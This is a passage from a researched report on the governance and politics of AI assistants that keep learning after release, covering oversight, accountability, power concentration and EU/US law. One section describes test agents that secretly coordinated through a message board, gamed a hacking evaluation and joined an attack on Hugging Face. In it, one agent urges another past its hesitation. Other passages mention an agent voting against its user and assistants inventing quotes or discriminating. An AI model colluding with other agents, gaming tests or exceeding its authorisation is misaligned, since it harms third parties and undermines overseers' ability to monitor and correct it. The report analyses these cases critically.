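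They also suggest designing AIs that are easier to forecast. One option is an update rule that pulls instances together when they have the same experience. For two states $z$ and $z'$, each update would satisfy

$$\|U(z) - U(z')\| \leq c\,\|z - z'\|, \quad c < 1.$$

Small differences then shrink instead of growing, but the effects of old lessons shrink too. With $c = 0.9$, a difference caused by an early experience would fall to about half a percent of its original size after 50 updates. Such an assistant would be predictable partly because it forgets, which is a drawback because people want these assistants largely for their memory.

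A developer could instead avoid this problem by stopping an instance from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or by pausing its learning when the monitor's confidence drops. Both measures make the product less useful, and developers don't have to adopt either unless the law requires it.

### Patterns that no single owner can see

Each restaurant's records might show a sensible response to a guest with a history of cancelling. Only someone who compared records from the whole town would see that wheelchair users never get a table at eight. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. Each organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern those agents help create.

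Under the framework, organisations whose agents deal with each other would share incident reports and combine some of their data, so that someone can look for patterns across all of them. They would also test their agents together, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe in a group. This could work among a few banks or on one marketplace, but on the open internet no operator sits between all the agents, so nobody is in a position to collect the data. The framework also doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, which might be a large part of what billions of personal agents do.

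An incident in July 2026 shows how easily people can miss what a group of agents is doing. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills using many agents that were supposed to work alone, but the agents found a place to leave each other messages and began working together. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

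The agents' behaviour changed once they were in a group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that divided up the work, offered each other expertise, and in some cases stopped their own tasks to look for things that might help the others. One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, until another told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. Testing one agent by itself would have revealed little of this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she at first wrongly expected a few agents to have broken out separately, or one agent to have created several helpers.

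OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of contacting each other came from their training before the tests, in which some of them had learned to work in teams. The incident is evidence that groups of agents are hard to oversee, but only indirect evidence about continual learning, because the instances had not diverged over months of separate experience. However, the message board acted as a shared memory for a while, since agents could pick up where others had left off. Instances with lasting memories could carry what they learned from each other into later jobs.

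All four parts of oversight had problems. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages on a message board, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board or see how much the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

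The attempt at correction only partly succeeded. Staff happened to wipe the message board when they rebuilt the affected system, but agents created a new one within days. Deleting the messages had not changed the agents' tendency to look for such a place. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The agents were clearly OpenAI's, but outsiders could examine only part of what had happened. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR has since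 called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, covering which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Afterwards, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' written reasoning and found that unauthorised contact between agents had become more common during an earlier training run. The company is now using much more computing power for such monitors. This is probably the largest trial so far of AIs helping to supervise AIs, but it was a favourable one, because OpenAI had already adjusted the monitors to look for the kinds of behaviour it knew had occurred. The trial does not show how well they would catch new kinds.

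The investigation was also easier than it would be with personal agents, because all the agents belonged to one company and their messages and reasoning were in readable text. If 700 personal agents with 700 owners and several providers did something similar, investigators would first have to obtain the records.

### Undoing what an instance has learned

An instance is easiest to correct when it keeps its lessons in text. The restaurateur can open a file, find the line about rival quotes and delete it. Companies have tried readable memory more widely than any other technical response, and several assistants already let users view and edit what they remember. However, users may not see everything, as with ChatGPT's summary page, and the earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 mini suggested that repairing one file may not be enough.

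An update log, recording what the instance learned, when, and from what, would make such repairs more precise. Suppose the restaurateur notices the false quotes in June and the assistant was last known to be honest in March. Without a log, he could restore the March backup and lose three months of useful lessons, or keep everything and hope to spot the bad notes himself. The log would let him find the first bad note and then look for later ones that it influenced. This would work best if the log also recorded which notes the assistant had read each time it wrote a new one.

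A log is less helpful when the weights change, because a person can learn very little from a list of a million small numerical adjustments. The developer could instead keep the examples that caused the adjustments, remove the bad ones and retrain from an older version. That might be reasonable for one shared model but would be very expensive for a billion private ones. The CodeBot article suggests a safer design, in which a stable part of the system holds the safety behaviour and a separate part learns. Adapters on a frozen base model come close to this. Still, the experiments with notes show that a frozen base can behave very differently depending on what developers or users add to it.

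Logs also put privacy at risk, because a complete record of what a personal assistant has learned is a detailed record of its owner's life. A company could keep the log on the owner's device and ask for it only after an incident, but then the owner could delete it. Cryptographic signatures would at least reveal whether someone had altered the log.

None of this undoes what an assistant has already done to other people. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, the owner can't reverse it alone. They suggest a waiting period before large transactions take effect. That would be a nuisance for a weekly fish order but sensible for a new lease on the restaurant.

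### Finding someone to answer for an agent

After an agent causes harm, investigators have to establish which agent did it and which person or organisation is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the first step can fail. The records may be incomplete, the decisive mistake may be hard to find even in complete records, or there may be no decisive mistake because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs help with the first two problems. In the third case, as when the wheelchair users lost their tables, investigators can only name the whole group of agents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who will answer for the system, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one agent at fault.

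Continual learning makes this harder even for a single agent. If the restaurateur's assistant invents a quote, the cause might be the developer's original training, a year of the owner's approval, a tip from another instance, or some combination. The developer could truthfully say that the version it tested was honest, and the owner that he never asked for lies. A log would help people work out how much each cause contributed, but they would still have to decide who should pay.

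Within a single organisation, the second step mostly requires good administration. Problems arise when several people's agents share one login, or when an agent works for many people and nobody records which of them it was working for at the time. According to Reid and colleagues, the technology to fix this already exists.

On the open internet, no authority can require every agent to carry an identity. Companies can issue identities to the agents they host, but nobody does this for agents that people run on their own computers. On Moltbook, which had over 1.5 million agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind them, or about one person for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free, automatic certificate service that nearly the whole web came to use. A similar service for agents would need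 funding and wide trust, and no organisation has taken on the job.

Even a widely used system of this kind would cover only agents whose owners chose to join. People with honest reasons for anonymity might stay out, and so might people who expected their agents to cause trouble. The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, eventually came forward but never gave a name.

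## Political power: many distinct AIs compared with a few

An agent's owner has only partial control over it. The restaurateur tells his assistant what to do, but the company that runs it can change it overnight, raise its price or switch it off. When something comes up that he has never mentioned, the assistant relies on values that come mostly from the company's training.

AIs can therefore be many in one political respect and few in another. People have downloaded Meta's Muse millions of times, and each copy serves its own user, but one company owns them all. If thousands of households run a free model at home, each controls its own copy, but every copy starts with values that one developer trained into it. A bank's 10,000 agents might pick up different habits from different customers but would all still serve the bank.

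Political scientists have a formula for the effective number of parties in a parliament, and it works for AI companies too. If company $i$ runs a share $s_i$ of all AIs, the effective number of owners is

$$N_{\text{owners}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If five companies own 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of AI instances, ownership is about as concentrated as it would be with 3.5 equal owners. This is true whether they run a thousand instances or eight billion, and it would remain true even if continual learning made the instances as different from each other as people are.

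### About ten minds in millions of copies

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns that a handful of AI minds could end up deciding almost everything. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that large training runs and data centres bring such advantages that one to five companies are likely to own the most capable AIs. Each company would then make many copies of the few AIs it had trained. If each ran a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would direct armies of robots and shape what people hear through their phones. Nobody yet knows how to give such minds particular values. If researchers worked that out, Kokotajlo expects that between 1 and 100 people would choose those values, most obviously the companies' chief executives.

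His argument assumes that AIs become far more capable than people, and that a million copies of one AI act as a bloc. Continual learning makes the second assumption less certain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) observes that copying an AI produces a population with identical motives if its goals are non-indexical, meaning that they don't refer to the AI's own position. A million copies that want less traffic on high streets share a goal, but if each copy wants to help its own owner, their goals differ, and the restaurateur's AI might argue against the photographer's. Learning from different experiences could push the copies' aims further apart, but wouldn't necessarily remove a goal they all had from the start, such as protecting the company that made them.

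Kokotajlo also described a more plural future, in which individuals own small clusters of chips and AI progress happens gradually across millions or billions of them. He thinks this would require early international coordination, because size is an advantage in AI. He prefers a world with a few AIs whose values everybody votes on, which might guarantee all people certain rights and a share of the profits. A few companies could still own the AIs but would no longer choose their values.

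There is some evidence that the public could write such values. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites experiments in which representative groups of people drafted a model's constitution, the document that sets out its values and rules. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures as models with developer-written constitutions, and showed less bias. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would let different political communities write different constitutions, since communities may legitimately have different priorities. Drafting a constitution is probably easier than getting a company that owned one of the ten minds to keep following the public's choices when doing so cost it money.

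### An AI that emulates its owner

In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) proposes giving each person an AI that shares that person's values. Gwern considers today's chatbots "aligned with their owners", the companies that sell adverts and subscriptions and have more to gain from replacing users than from helping them.

A guardian angel would be an AI that learns to emulate one user. It would train on the user's emails, chats and writing until it could predict what they would say, and it would keep updating its weights as new text arrived. When unsure, it would ask the user and train on the answer, so its questions would dwindle to a few hard ones a day. Under Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty, designers must not build in any influence over the user that doesn't come from the user. They would have to leave out a company's terms of service or ideas of social harmony,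 even though these might suit other AIs.

Gwern thinks such agents would allow more direct democracy than people now have time for. In the dispute over the high street, the restaurateur's agent could read the whole traffic report, vote on every amendment, and consult him only when it couldn't tell what he would want. Gwern argues that people would be right not to trust ordinary chatbots with this, because chatbots have political leanings of their own. He cites a case in which an agent voted the opposite way from its user and declined to explain why.

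A closer emulation might do more to fix a person's opinions in place. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a loop in which an assistant adapts to its user, the user's later beliefs adapt to the assistant, and each confirms the other. They expect this to become a problem for society if assistants replace sources that exposed people to disagreement, if long-term memory becomes common, and if companies gain more by keeping users than by correcting them. Gwern wants guardian angels to help users develop their ideals, and a good emulation's opinions might change whenever its owner's would. But if the restaurateur never goes to a council meeting, he won't hear the photographer's argument, and his agent will have no record of how he would have reacted to it.

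Gwern thinks designers don't have to solve drift in general, because an agent's values only have to change slowly enough not to matter within one lifetime, and the agent can always ask its owner. But the customer-service agent that began granting refunds after a single high rating suggests that values can also change suddenly, and asking helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. An AI that shares its owner's values will also share the bad ones. Gwern writes that a user's ethics are not the developer's problem, but they could well be a problem for other people, such as the fish supplier.

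The proposal also leaves some power concentrated. Gwern advises designers to start with a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, partly because private weights are expensive to run. At that price, agents for 8 billion people would cost at least $96 trillion a year, most of what the world economy produces, though Gwern expects cheaper versions to follow. Since few people want to run their own servers, the agents would run on tamper-proof cloud machines, with encryption to keep the host from reading their data. The host could still raise the price or cut somebody off. Gwern would give the startup's founders extra voting rights to stop investors from putting profit first, but this would also leave the founders in charge of everyone's agents.

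### Competition and values that nobody chose

Even if every AI began with its owner's values, competition could change which values survived. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasted AI "monotheism", in which one AI gains all the power, with "polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. He took the main worry about polytheism from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Because AIs can copy themselves quickly, they may compete for all available resources. Any value that used up resources would then disappear, whatever values developers had first given the AIs, and only AIs that pursued power and reproduction would remain.

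A gentler version could happen without any AI copying itself. Suppose 1 in 100 restaurant assistants invents rival quotes, and because owners copy the settings of whichever assistant saves the most money, the number of dishonest assistants grows 5 percent faster each month than the number of honest ones. Their share $p_t$ after $t$ months follows from

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,(1.05)^t.$$

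After ten years, 78 percent of assistants invent quotes. No owner voted for a dishonest market, and most of them only wanted cheaper fish.

Millidge replies that fierce competition doesn't usually produce sameness. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has taken over. One reason is frequency-dependent selection: when one strategy spreads, others gain by countering it, so its advantage shrinks. In the example, suppliers would stop believing quotes once most of them were false, and the growth rate of 5 percent would fall. (Honest restaurateurs would then find that nobody believed their quotes either.)

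He also argues that competition produced the human values people hope to preserve. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at people who cheat. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and duty. If AIs compete under similar conditions, they may develop similar values.

Those conditions are demanding. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain a bully. They need to gain from trade, communicate well, and remember how others treated them. They also need limited computing power, because an agent that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would not need a rule against cheating. Millidge acknowledges that AIs may not meet these conditions. Some may be far stronger than others, some may pursue a single goal forever and have little reason to trade, and some may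 merge instead of cooperating.

Continual learning would give agents the memory this requires, but it would also make old reputations less reliable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work in which advanced language models often failed to sustain cooperation in strategic experiments.

A bigger gap in Millidge's argument is that AIs could cooperate with each other and still treat people badly, as the booking agents did when they shared notes about wheelchair users. People might be too weak to join the coalitions that keep powerful AIs in check. Bostrom and Shulman raise the political objection that if nobody regulates this sort of evolution, whatever reproduces best in the very short run will override the values of governments and voters.

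### Better agents for those who can pay

Some people may also have stronger agents than others. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic let Claude agents trade on behalf of its employees, partly to see whether stronger models would have an advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people in the San Francisco office took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, and the agents then handled every negotiation. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals.

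The participants were colleagues trading with small budgets, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be over rents or wages. The losers didn't notice their disadvantage, which is the most worrying result politically because people rarely organise against a disadvantage they can't see. Learning on the job could widen the gap even between agents that run on the same model. For example, a landlord's agent that negotiates 200 leases a year might have far more to learn from than a restaurateur's agent that negotiates one.

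Agents could also overwhelm the channels through which people influence government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the effort of writing to an official used to keep the number of letters within what staff could read. Suppose a council asks for views on closing the high street, and 10,000 residents' agents each send a letter. At five minutes a letter, one official would need about five months to read them all. The council could group and count matching letters from identical agents, but agents that know their owners would write 10,000 different letters, each describing its owner's circumstances, such as deliveries or asthma.

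Even genuine letters can cause trouble. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that somebody cares or knows a lot, but any agent can write one. Residents also have a reason to send more letters if their neighbours do, which slows the queue for everyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect councils to respond with complicated forms or paid fast lanes, both of which favour people with money and better agents. If officials let an AI sort the letters instead, its mistakes will affect who gets a hearing.

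They suggest personhood credentials, which would let people prove to a council that they are real without revealing who they are. This would limit how many letters each resident could send, though an agent could still write them. They also recommend randomly chosen panels of citizens, which can't be flooded because nobody can volunteer for them. Some people reply that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that societies may now have years instead of decades to adapt, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to do so.

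### How learning could tie people to one company

Differences between instances could give AI companies more power over users by making it harder to switch. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel notes that a programmer can now start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's at no extra cost. Once an AI has learned on the job, replacing it will be like firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organisation and training a new one from scratch.

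Suppose the restaurateur would need 30 hours to teach a new assistant what the old one knows, and values his time at £20 an hour. Switching would take £600 worth of his time. His current provider could charge up to £50 a month more than an equally good rival, and switching would still not leave him better off within the first year. The provider can charge more the further his assistant differs from a fresh copy.

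Patel also expects the leading company to pull further ahead. The best model attracts the most users and the most valuable work, and feedback from that use improves the model, which attracts more users. Companies would also have a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it to the public in June 2026. If models learned mainly from use, a rival's model could have spent those months learning from customers. Earlier releases could leave less time for safety tests.

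However, feedback may have diminishing returns. A model learns much less from the ten-thousandth correction about haggling than from the first, so a smaller company might keep up on ordinary tasks and fall behind only on rare ones.

In a November 2026 article, *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun gives other reasons why a personal agent is harder to leave than a chatbot. It has access to the user's bank, calendar and email, and may have deals with the user's favourite brands. Large companies also bundle agents with products people already use. For instance, Google combines Gemini with Android and its search engine, and Meta combines Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram. Von Thun adds that these companies restrict rivals' access to those products and buy possible competitors.

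A company in that position could favour certain shops or news outlets through millions of agents at once. The agents might have different memories and manners, so users couldn't easily notice the common influence. Von Thun warns that users can't tell whether an agent is acting for them or for its corporate owner. He runs the European branch of an institute that campaigns against monopolies, but he concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of these harms have only begun to appear.

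### Exported notes and open models

As long as assistants learn by keeping notes, switching between them could stay fairly easy. If his assistant's memory is readable, as Claude's is, the restaurateur could copy its notes on his suppliers into a rival assistant in an afternoon. He would still have to reconnect his accounts, and he would lose any inferences that the company didn't show him.

Changed weights are much harder to move than notes. An adapter trained for one model generally won't work on another company's model, so having a copy of the file is little help to its owner. Patel's prediction is therefore most likely to hold where notes aren't enough, probably at firms that teach an AI a trade. Frequent new releases weaken the lock-in even there, because a firm that has to repeat its private training for every new model anyway loses less by switching companies. For personal assistants,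 the bundling and account access that von Thun describes look like the bigger threat.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer an alternative to depending on one company. Gwern estimates that they have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the leading private models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that not every country would need its own experts, because one capable member of a regional group could adapt a model for the rest. They recommend that public bodies use several providers and make it easy to switch between them.

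Open models disperse only some kinds of power. A few companies still supply the chips, and institutions tend to buy from big AI companies because those companies offer support and guarantees. Somebody also has to decide whose values an adapted model will reflect. A town that ran its own model for every resident would no longer depend on a distant company, but the council would control all the residents' assistants, including those of its critics.

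### Moral status and the vote

AIs with individual histories might eventually have political claims of their own. Those claims could rest on moral status, which something has if it matters for its own sake, as a dog does. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-future AIs are conscious to any degree, and they offer all their propositions very tentatively.

People would probably be more willing to grant an AI moral status if it had a year of history. If a company deletes one copy of a frozen model, an identical copy can replace it. But deleting the photographer's assistant would destroy something that exists nowhere else and that the photographer might miss.

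Whether history should matter is less clear. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, if it produces any, so identical copies would each count. They also suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same status however they came to exist. A copy made this morning with a year of another assistant's memories would then matter as much as the original. But they allow that theories in which relationships count may be an exception. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren, for example, argued that pets have a higher status because of their ties to people. On such a view, the assistant's year with the photographer could raise its status.

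One of their practical proposals is to store enough information to revive the most advanced AIs later, preferably the full state of each instance when it ends. They suggest a storage budget of around 0.1 percent of what it costs to run an AI. Copies of a frozen model could share most of the stored data, but each instance with private weights would need its own archive.

Voting rights are harder to extend to beings that anyone can copy. Suppose some AIs had the vote, and a town was about to reject a plan for its high street by 5,200 votes to 4,800. The losing side could win by making 401 copies of an AI that agreed with it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

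Variety among AIs would not prevent people from gaining votes by copying them. A campaigner could let a thousand assistants develop separately, pick the one with the most convenient opinions, and copy it. Giving all the copies a single shared vote would stop this at first, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share some rights and responsibilities. But copies that keep learning become different from one another, and somebody would have to decide when two copies had become two voters. If the law set that point at one year, campaigners would make their copies a year before the election.

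Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that illegally mass-produced copies could be given less political power than similar minds, so that nobody would gain by making them. This would penalise the copies for what their maker did. Regulating the creation of copies avoids this, but they accept that it would require monitoring privately owned computers. They imagine an AI inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of the search. Making the inspector's code public would let everyone check how it worked. But whoever sent the inspectors out would still have access to every private computer, so a rule meant to protect equal votes could concentrate power.

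A simpler answer is to give AIs no votes of their own. An agent could still cast its owner's vote, as Gwern proposes, and copying the agent would not add votes. But AIs with moral status, if any exist, would have no say over laws that affect them, including laws about when an owner may delete them. They could then become the abused subordinate caste that Bostrom and Shulman want to prevent.

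## Laws and rules for AIs that learn after release

Long before anyone has to decide whether AIs can vote, courts and regulators will have to deal with AIs that change after they are sold. Most existing rules assume that a company finishes and tests an AI before selling it.

Suppose that in January 2029 a hospital in the EU buys an assistant that estimates how risky an operation would be for each patient. A second system, on the ward, uses those estimates to set its alarms. It alerts nurses later for low-risk patients, because constant false alarms would wear the nurses out. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes linked systems like these. CERRE's members include companies and regulators.

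At first the assistant recognises 95 of every 100 patients who go on to have serious complications. It then learns from the hospital's records. Nurses pay less attention to patients it rates as low-risk, so they notice and record fewer of those patients' problems, and the records seem to confirm the ratings. The share it recognises falls by 0.4 percentage points a month, to about 85 in 100 after two years. One of the patients it misses dies after bleeding internally for an hour before the ward's alarm goes off.

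### Release, computing power and version

A rule that applies at release would have required testing the assistant in 2029, and it would have passed. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a more alarming possibility: auditors might check how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon before it goes on sale, and the model might then pick up dangerous knowledge through ordinary use in a drug company's laboratory.

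Other rules use the computing power that went into training a model as a rough measure of how capable it is. Both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do this. The EU's main threshold is $10^{25}$ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so if a model with 100 billion weights learned from 10 million tokens of hospital records, the learning would take about

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{7} = 6 \times 10^{18}$$

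operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. A billion instances that each learned this much would together use 600 times the threshold, but no single one would come near it.

Small models could also gain abilities without attracting attention. In an October 2026 column for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the lawyer Rahul Matthan describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment in which a one-billion-weight model wrote its own training notes and updated itself with them. The model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to over 70 percent. Solving one set of puzzles is far from being a dangerous ability, but a threshold based on a model's original training would not register even a large gain of this kind.

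Rules can also refer to a particular version of a model. The name GPT-4-0613, for example, identifies one specific model. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns from every conversation has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. The coding company Cursor already updates one of its models several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend. If each user's instance changes separately, there are at least as many models as users.

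Some lawyers would rather regulate AI companies' practices than individual models. That avoids having to define what counts as a version of a model, but Wilf-Townsend notes that it works less well if the important changes happen after a model has left the company.

### How the EU AI Act treats learning

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, covers systems that learn after release. Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the duties that deal specifically with learning apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or is meant for a listed use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. The hospital's assistant would probably count as a medical device.

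The company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name is the system's provider, and it must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

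Under the exception in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could cover both an assistant whose weights change and one that only writes notes.

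In the hospital's case, whether the exception protects the provider depends largely on what the provider wrote. Suppose it wrote that the assistant could adapt to local patients as long as it recognised at least 93 in 100 serious complications. The exception would have stopped protecting the provider in the sixth month, when the assistant fell below that limit. But if the provider wrote only that ratings would adapt to local patients, it could argue that it had foreseen the decline. CERRE notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write it. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment without an outside body.

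A run of small changes could also go unnoticed, since the hospital's assistant never lost more than half a point in a month. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. Otherwise it favours leaving routine updates alone, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a narrow reading of the rule, were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE describes its research as independent.

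In CERRE's version of the hospital example, the provider of the risk assistant releases an update that makes it more accurate for older patients, as the provider's plan allows. But the maker of the ward's alarm system validated that system with the assistant's old ratings, so the alarms may now work worse even though nobody has changed them. None of the hospital's systems, judged individually, has had a substantial modification.

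Article 15(4) covers the process that led to the death in 2031. It requires providers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). In that case, low ratings led to thin records, which led to more low ratings. The provider could have asked nurses to watch a few randomly chosen low-rated patients as closely as high-rated ones, and let the assistant learn about low-rated patients only from those few. It is uncertain whether the law required this, because a court would have to decide what "as far as possible" means. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify other shortcomings of Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

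Under Article 72, providers also have to monitor their systems after sale. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs immediate correction. If the assistant learns separately in 200 hospitals, the provider would have to check each copy against what happened to patients. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the planned compulsory monitoring template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

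The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the wording on substantial modification, feedback loops and planned changes. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

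### Change plans for medical devices

The United States already has a way to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ from one hospital to another, so a plan could in principle cover an AI assistant that keeps learning.

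For example, the manufacturer might let the assistant retrain every three months on the hospital's latest patients. The manufacturer would test each new version on 2,000 past cases in which doctors had confirmed the outcome, and reject any that recognised fewer than 93 in 100 serious complications.

Such a plan can work because the device has one defined purpose and doctors eventually find out whether its ratings were right. A general-purpose assistant has many uses, and much of what it does has no right answer. The maker of the restaurateur's assistant could hardly list in advance everything it might learn about suppliers, staff and landlords. The EU's rules judge a change by comparing the system with the version the provider first assessed, but CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment.

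Listing what must not change might be more practical. The company could promise that, whatever the assistant learned, it would still refuse to invent quotes and would still ask before spending more than £500. Testers could check both promises but, as with the drift checks described earlier, they would miss any harm that nobody had thought of.

### Whether a personal agent is covered

The EU's rules on learning mostly do not apply to personal agents. The Act places duties on "deployers", people and organisations that use an AI under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. The restaurateur is therefore a deployer when his assistant deals with suppliers, but the photographer is not one when her assistant plans a holiday. This distinction makes little difference here, because neither ordering fish nor booking flights is on the high-risk list, so the company behind the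 assistant has no duty under these provisions to reassess it or control its feedback loops.

A law firm's assistant would probably also fall outside them, since the list's entry on justice covers courts, not private lawyers. In a Mint column, Matthan imagines an assistant that learns from every opinion a firm writes and every correction a partner makes. It could become better than any general model at finding loopholes, including ones criminals would like to use.

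The legal position could change if the restaurateur used his agent to hire a chef. Under the Act, a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on top of a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. CERRE finds it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its staff just ask a general assistant to summarise some CVs. Agents make the question harder still, because an agent told to "find me a chef" might decide by itself to rank the applicants and reject most of them, without anyone having deliberately chosen a high-risk use. CERRE concludes that the Act is not well suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

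If the restaurateur did become a provider, he would need help from the company that sold him the assistant. The 2026 amendment requires such a company to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, though CERRE notes that the form of such restrictions still needs clarifying. If the exemption applied, the restaurateur would have to assess the system without being able to see how it works.

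In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises many personal agents. When the same corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the Office generally has sole responsibility for checking that they comply with the AI Act. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and order the company to keep records, but it can enforce only the duties in the Act.

### Inspections and certificates

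In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel suggests that governments wanting to check AI providers should inspect them every month or quarter, instead of treating the moment before release as special. If faults arise at random times and inspectors always recognise them, quarterly inspections would find a fault after about six and a half weeks on average, and monthly ones after about two. A two-week delay would have been short enough to catch the hospital assistant's slow decline, but could be too long for an agent that handles money and changes suddenly.

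Inspections would mainly help with oversight. They could also help maintain shared beliefs if inspectors asked a sample of instances the same factual questions and published how much the answers differed. The risk to privacy depends on who runs the tests. An inspector who examines an instance directly may see its owner's notes. A company could run the tests itself and share only the scores, but then the inspector would have to trust the company. The AI Office's powers come close to what Patel suggests, since its officials can enter offices, copy records and appoint outside auditors. However, the 2026 amendment lets the Office decide when an inspection is necessary and sets no regular schedule.

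The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour in real time. Test reports would state how long they remained valid, and exceeding a drift limit like the one described earlier could trigger a new evaluation. The hospital's assistant could then lose its certificate as soon as it became too inaccurate.

Continuous certification, which is still a proposal, would require auditors to have lasting access to what the AI learns from, how it updates and its current weights. That might be tolerable in a hospital, where strict rules on records already exist, but with a personal assistant it could give officials a permanent view of somebody's private life. Wilf-Townsend also warns that continuous monitoring of individual instances could raise real privacy concerns. The closest rule in force is probably the EU's requirement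 for monitoring after sale, which makes the provider responsible for the monitoring rather than the regulator.

### Who pays for the harm

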